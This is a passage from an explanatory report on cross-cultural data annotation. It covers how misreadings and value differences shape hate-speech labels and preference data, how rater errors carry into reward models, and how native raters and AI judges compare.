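The lowest agreement in any category was 42%, between the American and Chinese panels on memes about transgender people. There were only 19 of these memes, too few to be good evidence of a deep cultural divide.

### Countries or individuals?

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Participants rated the offensiveness of 4,554 English comments on a five-point scale, where 0 means "not offensive at all". At least three people from every region rated each comment. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), which analyses the same ratings, reports significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and in East and South-East Asia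 to 1.19 in the Arab countries.

Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in scores, compared with 2.9% for differences between countries and 0.7% for differences between regions. The rest presumably comes from the comments themselves and from chance. With thousands of participants, even a small difference between regions can be statistically significant.

Averaging the scores of three people reduces the individual part of the variation from 39.5 to about 13, still more than three times the 3.6 that country and region contribute together. It takes about 11 raters per country to bring the individual part down to about 3.6. With smaller panels, a gap between two countries' scores for a comment may depend more on who happened to be on each panel than on where the raters live.

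One comment about transgender athletes split the regions four to four. Most raters from North America, Oceania, Latin America and the Arab countries found it offensive, while most from Western Europe, Sub-Saharan Africa and the two Asian regions did not. Culture does not easily explain why North American raters would agree with those from the Arab countries but not with those from Western Europe. With as few as three raters per region, one person could have decided a region's label.

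The 2.9% seems to measure how severely people in a country rate comments overall, so it doesn't show that nationality hardly matters. People in two countries could give the same average score and still disagree about every comment on religion. The 39.5% may also include differences in how people use the scale, since two raters with the same opinion of a comment can give it a 2 and a 3.

Aroyo and colleagues published DICES, a dataset about conversational AI, in 2023. Davani and colleagues describe it as a resource for studying disagreement about whether conversations are safe. Homan and colleagues used a statistical model similar to the one that produced the percentages above to measure how DICES ratings differ across social groups.

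### Adding a note and asking again

A project can separate many misreadings from differences of judgement by explaining a post and then asking for the rating again. If a rater objects to the Harlem joke only after learning what it refers to, the first label was probably a misreading. The test needs a comparison group, because people sometimes change their answers for no particular reason:

1. Have a local panel and two similar outside panels rate the same posts.
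2. Write a short note for every post that explains unfamiliar words, names and events without judging the post.
3. Ask both outside panels to rate the posts again, but show the notes to only one of them.
4. Count how often each outside panel moves to the local label.

In an invented example, the outside and local panels disagree on 60 of 200 posts. To keep the arithmetic simple, both outside panels start with the same labels.

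| What happens to the 60 disputed posts | Number of posts |
|---|---|
| Outside raters with the note move to the local label | 38 |
| Outside raters without the note move to the local label | 10 |
| Moves due to the note (38 − 10) | 28 |
| Posts still in dispute with the note (60 − 38) | 22 |

About 28 of the 60 disagreements were therefore misreadings. Another ten would probably have disappeared without any explanation, because the raters were wavering. The other 22 remained after the outside raters read the note. With only 60 posts, the estimate of 28 could easily be off by nine in either direction. The test also can't show which posts were misread, since any of the 38 where the disagreement disappeared might have been one of the ten.

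Raters should get notes for the 140 undisputed posts too. If only disputed posts had notes, raters would soon realise that a note meant somebody disagreed with them. Notes could also reveal cases where the outside panel chose the same label as the local panel for the wrong reason.

A suitable note for the Harlem joke might be: "Harlem is a part of New York with a large Black population. The joke compares its residents to monkeys that swing from tree to tree." Adding "This is a vicious racist joke" would give the raters the answer. One way to check a note is to show it to people who don't know how its writer rated the post and ask them to guess the rating. If they usually guess correctly, the note is probably leading.

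The closest published experiment seems to be part of D3CODE. Half of the participants received a definition of "extremely offensive" language and the other half used their own. Regional differences were smaller with the definition but still significant. The definition explained the label and not the comments, so the experiment tested whether people were applying the same standard. It doesn't show whether explaining the jokes in the comments would have changed people's judgements.

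### What the note can't settle

Even a neutral note can sway raters. They may guess that the researchers want a different answer, or assume that anyone who explains a post must know how to rate it. To help rule this out, researchers could show the comparison panel a true but useless note, such as "Harlem lies north of Central Park". If the useless notes also changed many labels, the raters were probably reacting to being given a note.

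Outside raters also aren't necessarily right when they switch to the local label. In the Ethiopian study, an expert who had been in Tigray during the war missed the threat in "Clean the cockroaches". If that expert had written the note, they might have explained that the post was about insects, and outside raters would have moved towards the mistake. It is safer to have a second local person check the notes and to have the local panel rate the posts again. If the local raters change their labels, some of the misreadings were theirs.

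Some of the 22 remaining disputes may be misreadings. A two-sentence note explaining who a politician is can't give an annotator years of experience with how people talk about him. The note may also be wrong or unclear. The panels may also understand the word "offensive" differently, especially if one uses a translated scale. These 22 posts are the ones worth investigating further before calling them all differences of judgement.

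### Other ways to check

Raters should be able to answer "I don't know", but how often they do is a poor measure of how often they don't understand. In CREHate, Australians chose this option for 14% of their ratings of South African posts, South Africans for about 4%, and Americans for only about 3%. The first two figures are roughly what we would expect if people understand their own country's posts best, but the Americans presumably also knew less about South Africa than the South Africans did. Lee and colleagues think the Americans avoided the option because they were highly experienced workers. The researchers also warned raters in the instructions that they might reject the work of people who chose it repeatedly, which gave raters a financial reason to guess.

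Participants in D3CODE could choose "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose it for about 6% of comments, and people in Sub-Saharan Africa for about 2%. All the comments were in English, so it seems unlikely that the North Americans understood fewer of them. They may have been more willing to admit when they didn't understand. The option is most useful for finding individual posts that need a note, provided raters don't lose money by using it.

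Researchers can also ask the author. Whoever wrote the remark about cards could say whether it was a friendly joke, though someone accused of hate speech has a reason to claim that it was.

Another check is to have raters explain what a post means before they label it. If two raters give the same explanation but different labels, they probably have a difference of judgement. If one of them takes "377A" for a bus route rather than a law, the disagreement comes from a misreading. Someone who doesn't know the labels should compare the explanations, because a person who knows them may be tempted to treat the outvoted rater's explanation as a mistake.

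Each panel can also rate posts from the other's country. If Singaporeans flag fewer posts than South Africans wherever the posts come from, they probably have a higher threshold for hate speech. If each panel has trouble mainly with the other country's posts, the cause is more likely to be missing knowledge. Favouritism can produce a similar pattern, as it may have done when Moroccan raters were lenient towards Moroccan posts. Notes would help separate the two, because explaining a foreign joke should reduce misunderstanding but not favouritism.

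Projects can also ask about raters' values. In the D3CODE ratings, people who cared more about preventing harm than others in their country gave higher offensiveness scores. Davani and colleagues found that raters one point above their country's average on a five-point measure of care gave scores 0.14 points higher on average. If raters still disagree after the notes, and they divide according to their values, that is a sign of real differences of judgement.

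### Correcting misreadings

Once the test has shown that notes change labels, the project can use the labels raters gave with the notes instead of their first ones. In the invented example, the outside and local panels now agree on 38 of the 60 posts, and it doesn't matter much which ten of them would have changed anyway. The project should keep the first labels too, in case a note turns out to be wrong.

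An explanation of "377A" can also go into the glossary, alongside the code words from the war in Tigray. If most of the misreadings involve Singaporean politics, the project should probably send those posts to Singaporeans from the start. Either way, misreadings need correcting before anyone counts votes, because otherwise annotators who have never heard of Harlem can outvote those who understand the reference.

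### What happens to the minority view

If raters still disagree about whether a post breaks a written rule, the people who wrote the rule can settle the dispute by clarifying it. If raters are giving their own opinions, nobody is wrong, and the project has to choose how to combine their ratings.

The choice of method can leave a minority's opinion with almost no effect on the label. Suppose one rater in ten belongs to the group that a post insults, and 80% of the raters from that group find the post hateful, compared with 20% of the other raters. The table shows how likely the project is to label the post hateful under different methods.

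| How the project decides | Chance of the label "hateful" |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen rater decides | 26% |
| Majority of five randomly chosen raters | 11% |
| Majority of five, with each rater equally likely to come from either group | 50% |
| A single objection among five randomly chosen raters is enough | 78% |
| Separate panels of five | 94% for the minority's label, 6% for the other |

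Adding raters and taking a majority vote makes the label more consistent, but it also makes the minority's view less likely to affect it. Flagging a post if any one of five raters objects gives the minority more influence, but it also flags more harmless posts. If each rater independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless post, at least one of the five will object 41% of the time.

In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) simulated these effects with real ratings. The ratings came from 16,221 people in the United States, who each judged some of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on how toxic they were and whether they should be removed. In each run, Chen and Lee drew a team of 20 raters and let one randomly chosen member decide whether to remove each comment that the team had rated. They then compared how toxic a group of users, such as women, found the comments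 before and after the removals.

Teams tended to remove what people like themselves found toxic. The average toxicity that women perceived fell by 22.5% when men made up 10% of the team, but by only about 12% when men made up 90%. When most of the team was not lesbian, gay or bisexual (LGB), perceived toxicity fell by about 10% for LGB users and about 18% for everyone else. The reduction was as large for LGB users as for others only when about 40% of the team was LGB, far above their share of the population.

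Majority voting made this harder. When the majority of five moderators decided, the team had to be roughly 70% LGB before LGB users did as well as others, and roughly 60% Black before Black users did as well as white users. These results are less certain than those for a single moderator, because most of the 20 people on a team had not rated any given comment, so Chen and Lee had to estimate their decisions with a model.

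A team that matches the US population doesn't protect every group equally. In the main simulation, Black users had the smallest reduction of the four racial groups, from 10.6% to 13.5%, whether the team resembled the general population, Reddit's moderators, people with moderation experience or people without it.

The simulation can't show how much of this comes from misreadings. White raters may have left up some comments because they didn't recognise a slur, and a note might have changed their decision. The measure also ignores the harm of removing posts that should have stayed up. Chen and Lee cite research showing that people and software disproportionately flag posts in which users describe their own experiences of racism. A team that removed all those posts could still score well on reducing toxicity. Everyone in the study lived in the United States, so the same percentages may not apply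 between countries.

### Weighting groups or keeping labels apart

Weighting gives a group more influence than its numbers would. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues published in 2022, lets a developer choose which groups a classifier should reflect and in what proportions. For a post that insults Travellers, the developer could give Travellers half the jury seats. The developer can then change the proportions and see which decisions change.

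Someone still has to choose and justify the weights. Weighting a few raters heavily also lets their personal quirks strongly affect the result, so it is better to recruit more raters from the group before weighting them.

Keeping each group's labels separate avoids having to decide which group is right when the data are collected. A dataset can record that four of five Singaporeans and one of five South Africans found a post hateful, and later users can combine the labels in different ways. That is enough for a researcher studying opinion. A platform must still leave the post up or take it down, but with separate labels it can at least see whose view it is overruling.

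Developers can also keep each country's labels separate when training a model. Lee and colleagues put a country tag at the start of each post and trained one model to predict the label that raters from that country chose. Its scores were up to 8.2 points higher than those of models trained on one country's labels, but some were lower. These differences are uncertain because the test set contained only about 237 posts.

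Bui and colleagues got a similar but smaller benefit from local labels. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each country's labels for the memes. Accuracy on Indian labels rose from 62.3% to 69.4% after training on Indian labels, but it also rose to 68.1% after training on Mexican labels. So most of the improvement came from training on the memes, and only a little from learning what Indian raters thought.

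A company could save money by naming a country in the instructions and asking an existing model for that country's label. Lee and colleagues tried this with GPT-4. When they named no country, its answers matched the American labels 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean ones 74.7%. When they asked whether posts were hateful in Singapore, the match with Singaporean labels fell slightly, to 73.3%. In 2024, GPT-4o did no better when Bui and colleagues named countries. Both models are old, and newer ones may predict Singaporeans' judgements better. To find out, a company would need ratings from Singaporeans, including on posts where they disagree with each other.

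## Collecting preferences between model answers across cultures

In an invented example, a user in Mombasa asks a chatbot in Swahili when to get to the station for a bus that leaves at *saa tatu asubuhi*. This literally means "hour three in the morning", but Swahili speakers count the hours from about sunrise, so the bus leaves at nine. One answer tells the user to arrive by half past eight. The other says half past two, and adds that a taxi is safer than walking at that hour. The second answer is considerate and well written, and a rater who takes the phrase literally will probably prefer it, even though it would get the user to the station six hours too early.

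Model answers seldom contain warning signs for an outside rater, such as the odd spelling or slang often found in social media posts. Both answers in a pair are usually fluent, and any cultural error is in the substance, such as the wrong hour, an unsuitable gift or the wrong law.

Raters' choices are usually recorded without a reason, but some projects ask for one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries in which raters explained 44% of their choices in writing. If a rater writes "half past two leaves plenty of time before three", a Swahili speaker can spot the misreading.

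### Errors to expect

| Error | Invented example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | The rater has no idea what *saa tatu* means and picks either answer | Inferred from labelling, where some raters of unfamiliar Arabic dialects seem to have guessed |
| Choosing the longer or smoother answer | The rater can't check the hour, so the advice about taxis decides it | Raters do score longer answers higher, but nobody has shown that outside raters do so more |
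| Applying one's own etiquette or law | An American prefers a list of home-schooling textbooks to an answer telling a German parent that the law requires school attendance | Inferred |
| Preferring a refusal | A British rater rewards a refusal to say how to keep khat leaves fresh, though the user is in Ethiopia, where khat is legal | Inferred, and the nearest evidence points the other way |

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 language models and score the replies. Longer replies scored higher, even though the researchers had told the models to stay within 50 words. Refusals scored lower. Length, refusals and a few other features of style together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

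These raters judged replies to their own questions. Someone who wants to know about khat has good reason to mark down a refusal, and a longer reply may have told them more. A rater in Leeds reading a stranger's question about khat knows only that it mentions a drug.

Flattery, another error that people often suspect, doesn't show up everywhere. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked at prompts in Community Alignment that contained a claim by the user. In the English part of the data, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%.

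### How choices become rewards

Many reward models learn from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a reward, *r*, and assumes that the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B equal the difference between their rewards:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = r(A) − r(B)

P is the chance that a rater chooses answer A. If the two answers have equal rewards, P is 50%. If raters choose A nine times out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1 and the reward gap is ln 9, or 2.20. Training adjusts the rewards to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for who made a choice, so a choice based on a misreading counts as much as an informed one.

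Suppose local raters choose the better answer about the bus 90% of the time. Guessers choose it 50% of the time, and misreaders, who are sure that the bus leaves at three, choose it 20% of the time. These figures are invented, but the rewards follow from them:

| Who supplies the ratings | Better answer wins | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Local raters only | 90% | 2.20 |
| Half local raters, half guessers | 70% | 0.85 |
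| Half local raters, half misreaders | 55% | 0.20 |
| 40% local raters, 60% misreaders | 48% | −0.08 |

If misreaders supply a share *m* of the ratings, the better answer wins 0.9(1 − *m*) + 0.2*m* of the time, which is 0.9 − 0.7*m*. This drops below one half when *m* exceeds 57%, and the reward model then learns to score the answer with the wrong hour higher.

Guessers alone can't reverse the order, because even a few local raters keep the better answer above 50%. They can still do harm, because a reward model weighs several qualities at once. Suppose the model has learned from other prompts that a friendly tone adds 1.00 to an answer's score. With choices from local raters only, giving the right hour adds 2.20, so a curt correct answer beats a friendly wrong one by 1.20. When half the ratings come from guessers, the right hour adds only 0.85, so the curt correct answer loses by 0.15, even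 though neither group preferred the wrong hour.

### Why more ratings from the same people don't help

Collecting more ratings makes an average more precise, but it doesn't remove the effect of guessing. If half the ratings come from guessers and the other half favor the better answer 90% of the time, 100 ratings will put that answer's share at 70%, give or take about five percentage points. With 10,000 ratings, the margin shrinks to about half a point, but the share stays close to 70%.

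When most ratings come from annotators who misread the answers, collecting more ratings makes the result worse. If these annotators supply 60% of the ratings, the better answer still gets more votes in about three out of ten samples of 100 ratings. It almost never does in samples of 10,000, so the developer becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

Developers rarely collect many ratings for one prompt, but a reward model combines what it learns from similar prompts, so the same errors can add up across a dataset. Anthropic's early preference dataset contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, or almost 1,500 per rater, according to Zhang, Milli and colleagues. All are in English, and each prompt had only one rater. If many of the raters shared a misconception, there would be no second rating of the same prompt to reveal it.

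### What we know about the raters behind existing models

The best-known early case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI published in 2022. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) reports that InstructGPT's raters were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. It adds that the InstructGPT paper at least described its raters, which most datasets of human preferences since then have not done.

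Ryan and colleagues compared nine open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In this training, a model usually first imitates example answers and then learns from preferences. In one test, the models read transcripts of a guessing game and had to name the secret word that one player was hinting at. Before the training, they did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. Afterwards they did better with all three, but the gap between dialects grew from about one percentage point to up to 17.

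Most of this gap appeared during the first step, before the raters' preferences were used. Learning from example answers raised one model's accuracy by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. The preference step changed much less.

The models' answers to survey questions also shifted. Before training, Llama 2's answers were slightly closer to Nigerians' than to Americans', by 2.5 points on the researchers' scale. The chat version's answers were closer to Americans' by 3.5 points. The other models shifted in the same direction, although three of the four finished chat models were trained on GPT-4's preferences instead of people's. A developer can therefore end up with a model whose answers lean towards American opinion without hiring any American raters.

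Ryan and colleagues also examined the Starling reward model, which had learned from GPT-4's choices. They gave it 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had it score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its ranking of the countries correlated strongly with that of American adults in Gallup polls (0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023). But the chatbot tuned with this reward model didn't share the ranking, and stayed close to the model it was built on. Ryan and colleagues think this is because such questions hardly came up during tuning. A reward model may therefore have little effect on topics that the tuning prompts leave out, whether it is biased or well-informed.

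Some commentators argue that chatbots overuse words such as "delve" because African raters rewarded the word, which they say is more common in those raters' formal English. This explanation holds only if the word is in fact more common in their English, if they wrote or chose answers for the models in question, and if they preferred "delve" to a plainer word when the answers were otherwise about equal.

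The second link is especially weak. The Kenyan workers in the TIME investigation labelled toxic passages rather than compared answers, and InstructGPT's raters were mostly from elsewhere. A developer could test the explanation by pairing answers that differ only in the word "delve" and comparing the choices of raters from several countries. Until somebody publishes such a test, the explanation remains a guess. Even if it is right, a fondness for "delve" is a matter of taste and does users no practical harm.

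### Native raters and translated pairs

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of preferences from native raters. Its dataset has 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab, Japanese and some foreign cultures, with native speakers' scores for about 31,700 answers. The main raters were two Chinese and two Arab university students, and five Japanese graduates who had spent time abroad. Students who wrote new questions looked for posts about culture shock, so living abroad probably helped them notice things that people at home take for granted.

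For each question, Guo and colleagues paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and used the pairs to tune several small models. They also tuned the models on translations of two English preference datasets, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, whose preferences came from AI models. GPT-4o then scored the tuned models' answers to new questions on a scale of 1 to 10 by comparing them with answers written by people. The table shows the scores for two of the models.

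| Preference data | Gemma 2, Arabic | Gemma 2, Chinese | Llama 3.1, Arabic | Llama 3.1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 5.33 | 6.49 | 3.30 | 3.78 |
| Translated UltraFeedback | 5.77 | 6.38 | 3.88 | 4.16 |
| Translated OpenOrca | 5.56 | 6.26 | 3.46 | 3.26 |
| CARE | 5.85 | 6.90 | 3.87 | 4.89 |

In Chinese, CARE was clearly better, and both translated datasets made Gemma worse than before. In Arabic, translated UltraFeedback did about as well as CARE. The CARE data was also much smaller than most of the general datasets.

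Even a flawless translation of a preference pair can carry over a choice that no longer makes sense. Suppose an English prompt asks how much to tip a waiter, and the preferred answer is 20%. The Japanese translation would teach the model to recommend a tip to people who will mostly be eating in Japan, where diners don't usually leave one.

But CARE differs from the translated datasets both in its raters, who are native speakers, and in its questions, which are about culture, while the other datasets mostly cover general topics. Either difference could explain the better scores. To separate the two, researchers would have to give CARE's questions and answers to outside raters and train a second model on their choices.

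CARE also provides some evidence that native raters agree with one another. When additional raters from each group scored 75 questions apiece, their scores correlated with the original ones at about 0.9. However, Guo and colleagues had left out the most controversial topics, and two or three people can hardly represent every Arab country.

Being local doesn't mean knowing the answer, either. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers how many of the questions they could answer without looking anything up:

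| Type of question | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 96% | 100% | 87% |
| Everyday common sense | 100% | 90% | 93% |
| Foods, places and other particular things | 50% | 70% | 17% |
| Language, proverbs and slang | 56% | 20% | 23% |

A local rater will nearly always know how to behave at a dinner, but may have to guess about an old proverb. If a company gives the rater one minute for a prompt about such a proverb, the rater's choice between answers may be no better than chance, even though the company paid for local knowledge.

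### Local raters need a good answer to choose

PRISM and Community Alignment both have raters write the prompts themselves, so raters are less likely to misunderstand what a prompt means. For example, a person in Mombasa who asks about a bus knows which hour they mean. However, the data covers only what the raters think to ask, and the method can't be used to judge answers to questions that real users have already sent.

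PRISM's participants all spoke English. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that more than 40% came from the United States or Britain and over 65% were white. Where participants lived seemed to affect which models they liked. Of the 21 models, one ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on only 100 people vary a lot by chance, so these shifts are uncertain.

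They also simulated a small group picking one model for everybody. In the American sample, a model chosen by 100 white people suited the population as a whole slightly better than one chosen by a representative group of 100, but it left non-white people worse off, which a developer who looks only at average satisfaction would miss.

Community Alignment deals with a different problem, which is that the answers people choose between may all be alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, asking them to choose between answers that leaned towards different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. People's choices differed widely within every country, but the answers of the 21 AI models tested did not. The models' English answers matched only 41% of the preferences people expressed.

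The usual way to collect preferences is to have a model answer the same prompt several times. When the researchers did this, on average only 15% of sets of four answers included at least one that leaned towards tradition. A grieving user who would have liked a religious answer can't choose one if all four are secular. Asking a model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

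Using more varied answers also made preferences much easier to learn. The researchers took prompts from PRISM, had GPT-4o choose the answer closer to a given value, and tuned models on those choices using three methods. With the usual kind of answers, the tuned models beat the originals about half the time, as expected by chance. With the varied answers, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the experiment shows that the choice of answers matters but doesn't show whether people would have been happier with the tuned models.

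The final dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see whether raters disagree about the same prompt. Answers that express different values can still all be factually wrong. For example, four answers could take different attitudes to travelling alone at night and all give the wrong time for the bus, so raters need a way to reject the whole set.

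Agarwal and colleagues try to build preference data without raters. They took the answers that 2,000 people in 20 countries gave to a large international survey of values and had AI models turn them into about 500,000 examples, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. For example, a respondent's answer that children should learn obedience might become a prompt from a parent asking about a disobedient son. In both comparisons with other models, evaluators in India and Brazil judged the resulting models' answers more typical of their country's values. Evaluators in Japan did so in one of the two.

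This approach is cheap, and it reaches countries where raters are hard to find. The crowdwork platform the researchers used didn't have enough people in Malaysia or Zimbabwe even for the evaluation. But the evaluators saw only prompts from the 36 with the largest differences on an automated score, so the improvement on ordinary prompts is probably smaller. Surveys also record people's values but not conventions such as how they tell the time, so they can help a developer with differences of judgement but not with most misreadings.

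### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment seems to have given the same answer pairs to local and outside raters and compared their choices, so the errors in the table above are still mostly predictions. The sarcasm study with Indian linguists is only loosely related, and its insignificant loss in accuracy was measured with simple classifiers.

*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) comes closest. Native Arabic speakers from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria scored six models' answers to 1,623 prompts for cultural appropriateness and justified their scores. Three people, typically from different regions, judged whether each answer suited Arabic speakers in general, and the final label was the average of their scores. If a Sudanese rater gives an answer about Sudanese weddings a 1 and the other two give it a 4, the average is 3, which on this scale means "neutral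 or context-dependent". Researchers could mark which prompts depend on a particular country and use the individual scores to check whether that country's raters disagree with the others.

A proper test could work like this:

1. Collect Swahili prompts from Kenyan users, half of which require local knowledge and half of which don't.
2. Write two fluent answers to each prompt. For the prompts that require local knowledge, make one answer right for Kenya and the other right for somewhere else. Make the correct answer the shorter one half of the time.
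3. Have Kenyans who won't take part as raters check the facts, so that the local raters aren't marking their own work.
4. Give the pairs to local raters, to outside raters who read Swahili, and to outside raters who also get an explanatory note. Let everyone skip a pair, and ask for a reason for each choice.
5. Train a separate reward model on each group's choices, and test all of them on new prompts.

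If outside raters do worse only on the prompts that require local knowledge, the likely cause is that they lack that knowledge. If they do worse on the other prompts too, they may simply be less careful or weaker in Swahili. The last step matters because raters' errors might partly disappear, or get worse, during training.

About 200 pairs per group would be enough to detect a large gap, such as 90% correct against 70%. Detecting a gap between 90% and 85% would take closer to 700, assuming each rating is independent. The experiment would be affordable. The raters in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* spent about 25 minutes on each prompt with six answers, or 2,000 hours in all. That would cost about $36,000 at $18 an hour, the rate the Chinese and Arab raters for CARE earned. This experiment needs only two answers per prompt.

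### AI models as raters

Many developers now use an AI model to choose between answers. Such a model has been trained on far more text about Kenya than most people in Manila have read, but this does not guarantee that it judges answers as a Kenyan would. It is safer to treat it as an outside rater until local people have tested it.

In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, a test of reward models' cultural awareness with 8,576 prompts in ten languages. For each prompt, a reward model has to pick the right answer out of four. The researchers produced the wrong answers by giving AI models information about the wrong culture, so these answers are fluent and may be true elsewhere.

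The best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 76.5%, and GPT-4.1 scored 75.9%. Guessing would score 25%. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better. All the models did well on safety. Questions about values, which may have no single right answer, were the hardest.

Scores also varied by language. Qwen3-235B scored 83.4% in German and 69.9% in Arabic. It scored only 71.5% in English, so the amount of text available in a language can't fully explain these differences. The prompts differ between languages, so some sets may be harder.

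The researchers then changed some of the answers in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish to see what affected the scores. Changing the central cultural fact should lower an answer's score a lot, while rewording the answer, translating it or deleting the name of the culture should make little difference. Three of the ten reward models behaved this way. For the other seven, the superficial changes affected scores more than changing the fact did. A reward model with this flaw might prefer an answer because it contains "in Kenya", whether or not what follows is true of Kenya.

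A good score on a general test doesn't rule this out. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used 17 reward models to tune copies of the same chatbot, then tested the copies on cultural questions. Scores on CARB predicted the results fairly well. Scores on M-RewardBench, a general English test that its makers translated into other languages, hardly predicted them at all. GPT-4o helped write and translate CARB's prompts and also graded some of the later tests, so any blind spots it has could affect both CARB and those grades.

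AI judges do better when someone supplies the local knowledge:

| Test | What the AI judge had to go on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues (CARE) | An answer written by a person | Correlation of 0.93 with native raters' scores |
| *The Culture Within* | A written description of the local norm | The same verdict as human annotators 86% to 87% of the time |
| Zhang, Milli and colleagues | The name of a value, and two answers | Correct 80% to 91% of the time across five languages |
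| Zhang, Chen and colleagues (CARB) | The prompt and four answers | Correct 76.5% of the time for the best model |

The results use different measures, so they can't be ranked. In *The Culture Within* (2026), the two AI judges reached kappas of 0.72 and 0.73 with human annotators, but the judges and annotators had the same description of the norm. The test shows that models can apply a written norm about as well as people do. If the description is wrong, the models and the annotators will agree on the wrong answer.

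Training can also help. Zhang, Chen and colleagues taught a small model to write down cultural criteria before judging, and its score on CARB rose from 62.6% to 78.8%. They also retrained a different reasoning model on comparable data, and its score rose from 54.6% to 75.5%, so most of the improvement probably came from the data rather than from writing down criteria.

### Choices for a project

The easiest improvement is to let raters skip a pair they can't judge. If half the raters in the bus example are guessing and all of them skip instead, the developer loses half the ratings, but the better answer wins 90% of the rest and the reward gap returns to 2.20. Raters must not lose pay for skipping, and the skip option must be separate from "both are equally good", because training on a false tie has much the same effect as training on guesses. A third button, "both are wrong", would identify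 pairs in which neither answer has the right hour. These options don't help with raters who misread a pair without realizing it, because they see no reason to skip.

Because outside raters can misread answers, local raters should judge at least the prompts that depend on local knowledge. If, for illustration, 1,000 of 10,000 prompts are of this kind and each takes a rater ten minutes, one local judgement per prompt costs about $3,000 at $18 an hour. Recruitment and delays may cost more than that. These prompts are also hard to find, because some don't name the place they concern, as with the question about the bus, which doesn't mention Kenya. Routing prompts by language and dialect will find some of them, as will reviewing the pairs that outside raters skip and having local raters do spot checks.

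Notes are worth writing only if many raters will use them. A Kenyan who takes five minutes to explain *saa tatu* could have chosen the better answer in less time. But the note is worth writing if ten people will judge the prompt, or if an AI model will apply it to thousands of similar questions. Written reasons also take time, but a project can ask for them on a sample of pairs and use them to decide which notes it needs.

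Separate reward models for different countries make sense when people understand the answers but still prefer different ones. Splitting the data five ways leaves each model with a fifth of the comparisons, which makes random errors about 2.2 times as large. A single model with a country tag on each prompt loses less precision because it can learn shared preferences, such as for clear sentences, from everyone's comparisons. Either way, the developer has to decide which country's preferences apply to a Kenyan student in Oslo. A national reward model also won't satisfy everyone in its country. In PRISM's American sample, even the most popular language model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice out of four.

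Whatever the developer chooses, the prompts used for tuning have to include questions like the one about the bus. Otherwise, a reward model's knowledge of Swahili time could have little effect on the chatbot, just as Starling's preferences among countries barely affected the chatbot it helped to tune.
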